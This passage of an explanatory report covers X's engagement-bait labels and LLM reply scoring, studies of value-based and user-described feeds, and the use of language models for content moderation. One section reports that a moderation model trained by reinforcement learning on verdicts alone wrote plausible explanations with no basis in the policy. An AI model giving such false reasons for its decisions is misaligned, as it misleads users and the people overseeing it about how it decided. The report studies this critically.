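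### Posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks

Engagement bait is a post written mainly to provoke reactions that the ranking rewards, such as "Reply YES if you love your mother". A formula that adds points for every predicted reply favours such posts if they draw replies. X first used language models to target the payments that encourage these posts. In July 2026 it used Grok to remove engagement-soliciting accounts from its creator revenue-sharing programme, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026).

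The newer labels affect ranking. On 19 November 2026, X added labels to its code for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left the labels switched off. Grox's spam check applies them to accounts of any size. In its early December release, X began looking up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts while building a feed.

X's description of the reply label reads, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The share label likewise excludes predicted shares, including direct messages and copied links, and the click label excludes predicted clicks. When X labels a post for fishing for replies, it also applies the click label.

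The earlier worked example shows how much this could matter. That post had a score of 0.0537, of which 0.05 came from a 1 per cent chance of a reply multiplied by a weight of 5. Without the reply term, the score is:

0.0250 + 0.0050 − 0.0216 − 0.0047 = 0.0037

Under the August weights, the post loses 93 per cent of its score, although Phoenix's predictions have not changed. With December's higher weight for likes and larger penalty for "not interested", and the other weights unchanged, the score would fall by 86 per cent, from 0.0579 to 0.0079.

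The label lowers a post's score more when more of that score comes from predicted replies. The insulting post in the earlier example scored 0.0552, including 0.15 from predicted replies. If it also baited people into replying and received the label, it would lose that 0.15 and score −0.0948, and X would rank it below every post with a positive score. A photograph with a bait caption could keep most of its score if people were likely to like or repost it.

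Outsiders can't yet confirm that X applies the rule, because the final switch, inside the ranking step, is not in the public code. But the surrounding parts are switched on, and X would have little reason to fetch labels for 200 posts in every feed if it meant to ignore them. Labelled posts therefore probably lose these points already.

### Should fixed rules check the model's decisions?

X uses language models on replies in two ways. In the coordinated-spam check, the model proposes suspects, which fixed rules can reject. In the 0-to-3 scorer, a score of zero from the model is enough to demote a reply, and the only later check decides whether the account gets a label. Onyx Digital Intelligence prefers the first arrangement, calling it "the right way round".

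There are good reasons to agree. A program can check without error whether a thread's author has already answered someone, while a language model might miss the reply in a long conversation. The rules also give the same result each time, and X counts how many proposals each one rejects, so engineers could identify a rule that suddenly began discarding most proposals.

Fixed checks of this kind can only remove flags, so they tend to raise precision and lower recall. In the earlier invented example, a model flagged 80 of 100 rule-breaking posts and 70 permitted ones. If fixed checks discarded half of the wrong flags and a tenth of the correct ones, precision would rise from 53 to 67 per cent, and recall would fall from 80 to 72 per cent. X has not published the real figures.

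The rules also have gaps that a spammer could use. A network that places only one reply in each thread would always pass the two-post test, though another check might catch the repetition. If the network also controlled the account that started the thread, that account could protect the others from this check by replying to them. A model not bound by fixed rules could, in principle, recognise either trick. It could also adapt to a new kind of spam without an engineer changing the code.

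That flexibility is harder to check from outside, especially while the prompts are secret, and it makes any particular protection harder to guarantee. For example, the instruction never to flag the first post of a thread works only if the model follows the prompt, and Onyx Digital Intelligence lists no fixed check that would enforce it.

The mixed design seems better for penalties, because a program can test the conditions in terms such as "coordinated" and a wrong decision hides somebody's reply. There are fewer facts to test when ranking ordinary replies by usefulness, so a model's graded judgement is more reasonable there. The 0-to-3 scorer both ranks and penalises replies, but a zero brings the same penalty as confirmed coordinated spam without the same checks. It also works on conversations involving accounts with more than 15,000 followers, where a reply can lose the most readers through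 a mistaken zero.

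## Ranking by stated values or by a user's own request

X's reply scorer uses a language model to grade posts on a quality described in words. A platform could rank a whole feed this way, replacing predicted likes and replies with scores for qualities that users, researchers or the platform choose. The main argument for this is that people often react to posts they would not have asked to see.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter, found that users only slightly preferred the posts in their engagement-ranked timeline to those in a chronological one. They were less likely to prefer the political posts that the ranking picked. Yet Twitter's internal tests showed that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

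### Which values X's feed favours

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether X promotes posts that express the values its users say they hold. In September and October 2024, 715 Americans installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and the posts of accounts they followed. Quotas matched the sample to the US population by ethnicity, gender and party. A language model trained on human annotations identified which of Schwartz's 19 values each post expressed.

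The researchers estimated how the values in a followed account's post affected its chances of appearing in the For You feed. Schwartz sorts his values into four groups, and X treated the groups differently. Positive numbers in the table mean X promoted posts expressing those values, and negative numbers mean it demoted them.

| Group | Examples | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, obeying rules, security | +0.133 |
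| Openness to change | Independence, novelty | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, equality, protecting nature | −0.054 |

Epstein and colleagues then compared the values that X promoted with each participant's ranking of the values. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Participants' rankings correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X promoted.

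The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the team repeated the study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and a slightly positive 0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore seems reliable, but the evidence that X's feed works against Republicans' values seems weak.

Replies may explain part of the mismatch. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly against their values (−0.07). Only 6.8 per cent of the recorded reactions were replies, but Twitter's published weights were much higher for replies than for likes. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could lead the ranker to show more of them.

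The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 reactions from 149 people. If replies make up the same share of these as of all reactions, the finding about replies rests on roughly 65 of them. The study is observational, and it leaves out posts by strangers, which make up much of a For You feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university summary of the work, overstates the result by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found that pattern only in replies, and only among Democrats.

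X has also changed its ranking since 2024. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company knew angry replies were spreading provocative posts. Bier wrote that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and he claimed this cut such content by an order of magnitude. In the August code, the bonus for mutual followers adds 15 points to the reply weight, making it four times as large, so "15x" may refer to those points.

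### Turning values into a score

If engagement is a poor proxy for people's values, a platform could ask users for their values directly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system around Schwartz's values that does this in three steps.

First, the language model GPT-4o receives a post's text, images and links, together with definitions of the 19 values and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. It gives the post a score for each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user then sets a weight for each value between −1 and 1. Finally, the system calculates:

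Score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.25 and achievement −0.5. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick friend might score 5 for caring and 2 for tradition, for a total of 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. A post announcing a promotion at work might score 1 for caring and 6 for achievement, for a total of 1 − 3 = −2, so it would appear far below the first. X uses the same kind of weighted sum, but here the user chooses the weights, and the scores describe the post instead of the viewer's likely reaction.

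The researchers checked the model's scores against human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on a scale of 0 to 6, and a single person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07, so the model did about as well as one more human rater. Both errors are large for that scale because people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

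In the first experiment, 141 American users of X completed a questionnaire about their values. The system then reordered posts from each person's For You feed by one value that mattered to them. Participants saw this feed beside X's original, both unlabelled, and had to pick the one with more posts reflecting the value. They were right in 76.1 per cent of 564 trials, against 50 per cent for guessing. Fifty-two people got all four of their trials right, about six times as many as chance would produce. Accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for avoiding upsetting others to 100 per cent for power, though only four people were tested on power. Among the 39 people tested on caring, it was 90 per cent.

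In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed several. A control panel with 19 sliders therefore gives people more choices than they can easily see reflected in their feed.

The experiments tested whether people could recognise a reordered feed, but not whether they would rather read it. The researchers also found almost no correlation (0.06) between X's order and the order that users' sliders produced, and took this as a sign that current ranking ignores the values users want. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero with X's order.

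Someone also has to choose the list of values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prefer Schwartz's because psychologists have tested it in many cultures and it describes which values conflict. They had to rename several values so that ordinary users could understand them. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o may interpret posts according to Western values, which would be hard to detect because no objectively correct labels exist. A platform or government could also use the same software to impose values on people by setting the weights for everyone.

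Because the 19 values are the same for everyone, a platform would need to score each post only once and could then apply any user's weights with simple arithmetic, which makes cost less of an obstacle. X already sends posts to language models for labelling, so scoring them for values would extend work it already does.

Narrow feeds are harder to avoid. The Stanford team has made a Chrome extension that reorders X by a user's stated values, and Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were "a very scary and dark reality". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move the prevalence of any value from what is typical in the population. That would keep some opposing views in the feed, but it would also override the user's request, and someone would have to set the limit.

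### Moving partisan hostility down the feed

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports an experiment on people's X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model found posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and the researchers moved those posts up or down to test the effect on the people reading them. They did not need X's cooperation, because a browser extension intercepted each feed, sent it to their server and displayed it in the new order. This added about three seconds when the feed first opened.

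The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes software that identified political posts and then checked each one for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence, distrust of other people and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met that threshold.

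The researchers ran two parallel experiments, which 1,256 people completed. One demoted hostile posts (727 people) and the other added them (529 people), and each had a control group whose feed stayed the same. After three days without changes, the new ranking ran for a week. Demoting hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with the control group, and adding them raised it by 23 per cent.

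Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After the week, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be tiny, but opposite results in two separate experiments make a chance result less likely. The researchers compare the changes to roughly three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States.

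Demotion also lowered anger by about five points and sadness by about four on a 100-point scale in short surveys inside the feed. These emotional effects did not appear in the final survey. That survey took place the day after the week ended, so it is unknown how long the warmer feelings lasted. All participants were American partisans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of political content, and two thirds of them were Democrats.

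The preprint reports no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The researchers take this as a sign that platforms could make the change without losing much engagement, but their data can't establish that. In the demotion experiment, people liked 4.15 per cent of posts, against 4.96 per cent in the control group, a relative fall of about 16 per cent. The study was too small to tell whether this fall was due to chance. Much smaller changes can matter to a platform. LinkedIn, for example, considered a gain of 0.2 per cent in daily engagement worth reporting.

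The demotion group's feeds still contained every post that X had selected, because the researchers were concerned about censorship, co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University. But the researchers chose the eight attitudes, and one of them, opposition to cooperation between the parties, is also an ordinary political position. A post that expresses only that attitude is not demoted, because demotion requires four. A platform could lower this threshold without most users noticing, since 74 per cent of participants saw no effect on their experience of X.

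### A longer test on three platforms

A much larger experiment shows what happens over months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, some of which came from a competition among researchers:

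- Promoting posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Promoting the same qualities while demoting insults, identity attacks and moral outrage.
- Replacing political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- Replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- Adding news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

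Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The effect is small but close to the earlier result, although in this experiment people also became cooler towards their own party. Only the second and fifth rankings had statistically significant effects on their own. The experiment found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

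Hostility was one of ten main outcomes, and its result passed only the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so it would be fairly weak evidence without the earlier experiments that found an effect in the same direction. Some participants dropped out, and the final survey drew 3,739 responses, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed.

Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. A feed can therefore lower hostility without driving people away. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts challenging stereotypes. Both rankings added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and the researchers suspect that the additions displaced posts people cared about.

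Researchers picked the goals for these feeds, and the participants did not choose among them. Satisfaction fell slightly, which is an argument for letting people state their own goals.

### Feeds that users describe in words

Written requests can express preferences that sliders and keyword lists cannot. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* gives the example of asking for posts that are funny or not depressing, which would be hard to do with keywords. Bonsai is a research system for Bluesky, a social network that gives outside developers access to its public posts. Users describe a feed in ordinary language and then refine it. The software plans the feed, finds sources, filters the posts and ranks them. Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks and were able to discover new posts and filter out irrelevant or toxic ones, but the group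 was too small to show how popular the idea would be.

Bonsai works only on decentralised networks, so users of X or Facebook depend on what those companies offer or on browser extensions like those in the experiments.

Bluesky launched its own version, Attie, in 2026. Users describe the posts they want, and a "coding agent" turns the description into a feed, according to a blog post by Jay Graber, the company's chief innovation officer, quoted in heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*. At launch, Attie was an optional app separate from Bluesky, and APH Networks' *Bluesky's Attie AI Will Let You Request Custom Feeds* reported that people had to join a waiting list for the test version.

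A short request leaves many decisions to the model, and *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) found that models told only to "rank these posts" tend to favour polarised ones. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people also struggle to describe what they want. Someone who asks for news about "my community" may not think to say which place they mean.

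One solution is for a language model to interview the user about what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and what tone or style the posts should have. The model then writes a detailed specification, including what to leave out. In an experiment, 400 people first described a feed in their own words. Some then did the interview, while the others wrote a second description with the help of a list of things to consider. The software built one feed from each person's first description and another from their interview or second description, drawing on the same stock of Bluesky posts, and showed the two side by side.

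Of the people who did the interview, 48 per cent preferred the feed it produced, 29 per cent preferred the feed from their first description, and 23 per cent had no preference. Those who wrote a second description were almost evenly divided. People liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22 per cent. In their original feeds, they liked 50 per cent and disliked 28 per cent.

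The interview helped, but nearly a third of participants preferred the version they had written unaided. Some of them found the interview feed repetitive. A detailed specification can exclude most of what a person would have enjoyed, especially when few posts match it. Participants could guess which feed they had worked harder on, which may have biased them toward it.

Participants in the interview often repeated the model's suggestions in their answers, and some copied them word for word, so the preferences they stated may not have been entirely their own. Popowski and colleagues see the suggestions as helping people form preferences, but a company that controlled the interviewer could also use them to steer users.

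Ranking by a written request also takes much more computation than ranking by a fixed list of values. The system took several minutes to check 10,000 to 20,000 posts for relevance to one person's request and rate the relevant ones. A platform can't simply reuse those results for the next person, whose request will be different. At 10,000 posts each, a thousand users would need ten million relevance checks. The researchers propose finding candidates with embeddings, as LinkedIn does, and training smaller models to do the ranking. Either change would reduce the computation, but a smaller model may follow an unusual request less faithfully.

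Feeds that users write themselves can be narrower than value-based ones, because a user can exclude all news or every opposing opinion. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people keep several feeds for different purposes, and that the software recommend more balanced options. They also warn that someone could publish a feed that collects posts by vulnerable people and directs harassers to them. Small accounts that now go largely unnoticed would be especially exposed.

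It is unclear whether people would keep using feeds like these. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People found the first kind more tempting and enjoyed it more, but the second kind left them feeling better off and more inclined to use the service again. That inclination was only a stated intention, and people in the slider and interview experiments used their feeds for only one session. Bluesky users have made tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, so there is some lasting demand for choice. But many of those feeds rely on keywords and fixed rules, and the totals don't show how often people return to a feed after trying it.

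## Applying written content rules with a language model

Software that builds a feed from a user's written request can also check posts against a platform's written rules. Mistakes matter more in moderation, because a wrong verdict can remove a post and may count against its author's account, while a poor match in a feed wastes a moment of someone's attention.

### From a rule to a decision

Suppose a platform bans threats of violence and someone posts, "I'm going to destroy you on Saturday." *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers have a model judge such a post. The policy prompt contains instructions on what to look for, the rule as a series of steps, and the post. It can also include the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. If the biography mentions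 a chess club and a recent post is about Saturday's tournament, the sentence is almost certainly a joke.

The model returns a label for each step, followed by a final verdict. The software also records the probability that the model gave to "violation" and compares it with a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using posts whose correct labels they know, for example at the point where 90 per cent of flags are right. A platform can also use two thresholds. If it chose 0.95 for removal and 0.6 for review, it would remove a post at 0.97, send a post at 0.7 to a human reviewer, and leave up a post at 0.2.

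Thresholds work only if the probability reflects how doubtful the case is. Models that reason in writing before they answer tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model produces the label. Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they ran the model several times on each post and averaged the probabilities. With precision held at 90 per cent, four runs raised recall by five percentage points, and more runs did not raise it further. Second, they asked the model for an initial verdict, then for answers to narrow questions, such as whether the post contains a link, and then for a final verdict. On one task, this raised recall at 90 per cent precision from 5 to 59 per cent with the same model.

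*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) tested policy prompts on 2,115 texts from a large music platform and reports that changing a prompt's format may alter the verdict on particular items even when the overall scores look the same. A platform that reformats its rules should therefore test the new version before using it.

### How rare violations multiply wrong flags

Suppose people publish 100 million posts a day and 0.5 per cent break a rule. That makes 500,000 violating posts and 99.5 million permitted ones. A model with 90 per cent recall finds 450,000 of the violating posts and misses 50,000. If it also flags 1 per cent of the permitted posts, it produces 995,000 wrong flags, more than twice the number of correct ones. The general formula is:

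Precision = (recall × share violating) / (recall × share violating + false positive rate × share permitted)

With these figures, precision is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00995), or 31 per cent. The table shows how precision changes with the false positive rate if recall stays the same.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450,000 | 995,000 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 450,000 | 99,500 | 82% |
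| 0.05% | 450,000 | 49,750 | 90% |

Having a person check every flag would be impractical at the 1 per cent rate. If each check took one minute, the 1.4 million flags would take about 3,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

The result depends heavily on how rare violations are. If half of the posts broke the rule, the same model, with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, would have a precision of 99 per cent. Many test sets contain a large share of violating posts, so high precision on them is weak evidence of how many flags would be right on a live platform.

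### Prompting a general model

The simplest approach is to give an existing model the rule and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. This needs no training data, although a platform still needs some labelled posts to set the threshold and check the results. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way on Bluesky, which publishes its moderation decisions. Four were proprietary, including GPT-5. The other three were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

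The researchers used 3,306 English text posts. Some carried Bluesky's labels for rudeness, intolerance or threats, and the others were random unlabeled posts. Two of the researchers also judged posts themselves. The prompts were short and defined rudeness in a single sentence.

On posts where Bluesky and both researchers agreed, the open-weight models had a recall of 81 to 97 per cent and a false positive rate of 0 to 9 per cent. The proprietary models had a recall of 72 to 98 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 to 7 per cent. The models flagged 95 to 98 per cent of the rude posts, but also 4 to 9 per cent of the acceptable ones. For intolerance and threats, their false positive rates were at most 2 per cent, but most of them missed far more violations than they did for rudeness.

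On the full rudeness set, the models matched Bluesky's labels 84 to 91 per cent of the time, about as often as the human judges matched one another (83 to 92 per cent). The study is good evidence that a small model can replace a large one for clear cases in English, but weaker evidence about hard cases, because the recall and false positive figures leave out every post on which the human judges disagreed. The scores for some proprietary models also reflect other software. Microsoft's content filter blocked 324 posts in the threat test before GPT-4o could answer, and the researchers counted each block as a "yes".

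Even the best false positive rate for rudeness would be far too high for automatic removal. At 4 per cent, the platform in the worked example would wrongly flag nearly four million posts a day, and about one in nine flagged posts would be rude.

Cost is the other obstacle. At one cent a call, checking 100 million posts a day would cost $1 million daily. Open-weight models avoid the per-call fee, but the platform has to supply the hardware.

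### Training a small model to follow any rule

Chakrabarti and colleagues built CoPE, a model with nine billion parameters, to apply whatever rule it receives instead of learning one fixed idea of hate speech or harassment. They estimate that it is about 1 per cent of the size of a frontier model. Their method, contradictory example training, shows the model the same post under conflicting rules. For example, a hostile remark about a religion might break a policy that bans all demeaning comments, but not one that bans only calls for violence. Because the correct label changes with the rule, the model can't do well by memorising what hateful posts look like.

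This works only if each rule has a clear answer for each post. The team therefore tested the wording of every policy:

1. A person drafts the policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated labelling tool based on GPT-4 labels the same posts under both versions.
3. People examine only the posts that received different labels, and revise the policy where its wording caused the difference.
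4. The team repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The team then wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy and, for some subjects, made small changes such as removing one protected group from a list. This produced roughly 15 to 25 versions of a policy, each with its own labels for the same posts.

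The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger model that received the same rules as prompts.

| Test | CoPE precision / recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o precision / recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% / 93% | 91% | 97% / 78% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 80% / 88% | 84% | 91% / 78% | 84% |
| Incivility | 93% / 87% | 90% | 64% / 89% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% | 89% | 95% / 72% | 82% |
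| Self-harm | 83% / 93% | 88% | 84% / 93% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% | 73% | 100% / 17% | 30% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o in every comparison. But most of the tests used rules and labels from the same process that produced the training data, which probably helped CoPE. The two models tied on the outside dataset. CoPE also had more trouble with harassment than with the other subjects, and the researchers could not tell whether this was because the data was inconsistent or because the subject is difficult.

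CoPE needs little computing power because it fits on a single graphics processor and returns only a 0 or a 1. The researchers report that it answers in under 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Their limit for checking posts before publication was 100 milliseconds, so this result does not show that CoPE is fast enough for that use. Its output also does not explain the decision to users.

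OpenAI has released larger open models that reason about a written policy before answering. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the 20-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 82.9 per cent on the company's moderation dataset, compared with 79.8 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning. On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-5 did slightly better, scoring 81.0 per cent to the smaller model's 79.9. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading models. A trained classifier may therefore remain the better choice for a rule that seldom changes, if the platform can afford the labels.

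### Reinforcement learning on a platform's own cases

Expert labels are slow to produce. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues estimate that moving from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

A team of researchers tested whether reinforcement learning could reduce the need for labels. The model answers the same case many times, a scoring system rates each answer, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. Most of the experiments used a seven-billion-parameter model from the open-weight Qwen family that can read both text and images. The team trained it on three enforcement tasks drawn from Meta's production data.

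With only a few hundred examples (200 on one task and 661 on another), the model often matched or beat one trained on tens of thousands of labels by ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct answers. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand labels and then adding reinforcement learning typically raised recall at 90 per cent precision by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Choosing the training examples carefully further reduced the number of labels needed. An untrained model answered each of 677 examples six times, and its answers conflicted on 61 of them. Training on those 61 alone gave an F1 score of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set. Finding such conflicts requires no labels, so a platform could pay experts to label only those cases.

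When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving little more than the answer. They then added rewards for the right format, a suitable length and sound reasoning. Another model or a person rated the reasoning against a checklist. On one task, the added rewards raised the F1 score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 0.49 to 0.61, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its precision on that task was 54 per cent, so nearly half of its flags were wrong.

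Longer explanations did not always give the real reasons for a decision. After fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, the model wrote plausible reasons that matched the expected label but had no basis in the policy. A platform that showed these explanations to users could be giving them a false reason for a correct decision.

Reinforcement learning also replaces some labelling costs with computing costs. On one task, recall at 90 per cent precision rose from 18 per cent with training batches of 128 samples to 81 per cent with batches of 1,024. These are Meta's own figures, and the paper identifies the three tasks only by number, so outsiders cannot tell which rules the results apply to.

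### Sending only the doubtful cases to an expensive model

Platforms can combine large and small models in a cascade, where a cheap model screens every post and an expensive one checks only the doubtful ones. In the worked example, a cheap model with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate flags 1,445,000 posts. If a larger model rechecks only those and keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, 427,500 correct flags and 99,500 wrong ones remain. Precision rises from 31 to 81 per cent, and at one cent a call the larger model costs $14,450 a day, compared with $1 million if it checked every post. Recall falls to 85.5 per cent, because the larger model doesn't check the posts that the cheap one missed and wrongly clears some that it caught.

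*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade of this kind that TikTok uses for videos. A lightweight first stage compares the embedding of each new video with those of known harmful videos and passes on only the close matches, about 2.5 per cent of the total. A language model that can process images then answers a yes-or-no question about the rule, and the software turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score. Wang and colleagues report that the cascade uses 1.5 per cent of the computing needed to run the large model on every video.

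In a live test covering 12 kinds of violation, the cascade increased automatic actions by 41 per cent and precision by 19 per cent. In offline tests, the language model's best F1 score was 61 per cent, against 37 per cent for an older classifier. The offline tests used only videos that the earlier stage had passed on, so the F1 scores do not count harmful videos that it discarded. The researchers acknowledge that the system can miss violations when that stage discards them. It is especially likely to miss a new kind of harmful video if the video resembles nothing in the collection.

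OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for text that its own models produce. Small classifiers pick out anything related to sensitive subjects such as biology or self-harm, and a reasoning model then checks it against a detailed policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, this kind of safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of all computing in some recent launches, a share that few social media platforms could devote to moderation.

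### A benchmark of fast decision models

The newest candidates for the cheap stage are decision models, which one vendor calls System One models. They read a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer in one step, without generating text. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes how software can accept an answer whose probability reaches a threshold and send the remaining cases to a stronger model or a person. In one earlier test that the paper reviews, such a cascade kept nearly all of the stronger model's accuracy at a little over half of its price.

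Two of the best known are Jev, a commercial model of undisclosed size, and Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters, less than a twentieth of CoPE's size. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Jev takes 70 to 500 milliseconds to answer and Laya about 33.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested both on five datasets. The hardest contained 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments, where one comment in each pair broke a rule of its community and the other did not. For each comment, a model had to pick the broken rule from the community's list or answer that no rule was broken, so always answering "no rule broken" would score 50 per cent. They also tested whether it helped to show a model the five most similar comments from the same community, with the moderators' decisions on them.

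| System and information | Correct outcomes | Violating comments matched to the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no rule broken" | 50.0% | 0% |
| Jev, rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3% | 26.5% |
| Laya, rules only | 35.8% | 3.9% |
| Laya, rules and past decisions | 37.1% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.2, which also received the surrounding discussion, scored 57.7 per cent in an earlier study. Jev's best score was similar, but Jev reached it by answering "no rule broken" more often, and it found the right rule for only about a quarter of the violating comments. The row with both rules and past decisions better reflects how well Jev enforces rules.

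Past decisions helped more on Facebook's hate-speech policy, which the dataset divides into 41 rules. They raised Jev's share of correct outcomes from 29 to 52 per cent. Human moderators also learn a rule from how others have applied it, so it makes sense that examples help. But a model that copies past decisions can copy their mistakes and biases.

Jev did much better when asked only whether a Bluesky post was safe, answering correctly 86.7 per cent of the time when it had past decisions to consult. If a platform acted only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it could settle 72 per cent of the posts automatically, with 94 per cent accuracy. On the Reddit test, with rules and past decisions, the same threshold covered 41 per cent of comments, and only 68 per cent of those answers were right. A threshold that works for one rule can therefore fail for another, so a platform has to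 check it for each rule. Laya's confidence was little help in finding its errors.

### Gains over older classifiers

The clearest benefit is that a platform can change a rule by editing its text, but the model does not always follow the edited rule. *GMP* (Dong, She et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models with different rules for settings such as esports chat and shopping reviews. The models performed worst when a rule allowed something that their safety training discourages, such as discussion of sexual topics on a health forum.

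Dong and colleagues also found that models tend to overlook less common violations in posts that break several rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score was 0.79 when every label counted equally, but 0.54 when every category counted equally, because it did poorly on rarer categories such as drug abuse. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Language models should also help with languages in which platforms have few labelled posts. Laya, for instance, covers more than 100 languages. But there is little evidence that language models help in these cases, because Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English and the Bluesky study covered only English posts.

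Policy prompts can include context that older classifiers often lacked, such as the account details in the chess example, but models don't always use it well. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models on 2,166 combinations of image and text, using platforms' public rules. They could often spot relevant evidence, but they had trouble working out how rules interact, judging whether they had enough evidence, and changing a verdict after receiving the missing context.

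### Satire, missing context and disputed rules

Some rules depend on facts that the post does not contain. For example, a model cannot enforce a Saturday-only rule without the date. In the Reddit test, GPT-5.2 scored 69 per cent on civility rules but 42 per cent on rules that apply only on certain days and 30 per cent on rules about location. The last two groups contained only 18 and 25 pairs respectively, so their exact figures are uncertain.

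Satire is difficult because a parody can repeat a hateful claim almost word for word in order to mock it, so the verdict depends on what the author meant. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left out rules that require a judgement about an author's intentions or the truth of a claim, so we can learn little from CoPE's scores about how well it handles satire or misinformation.

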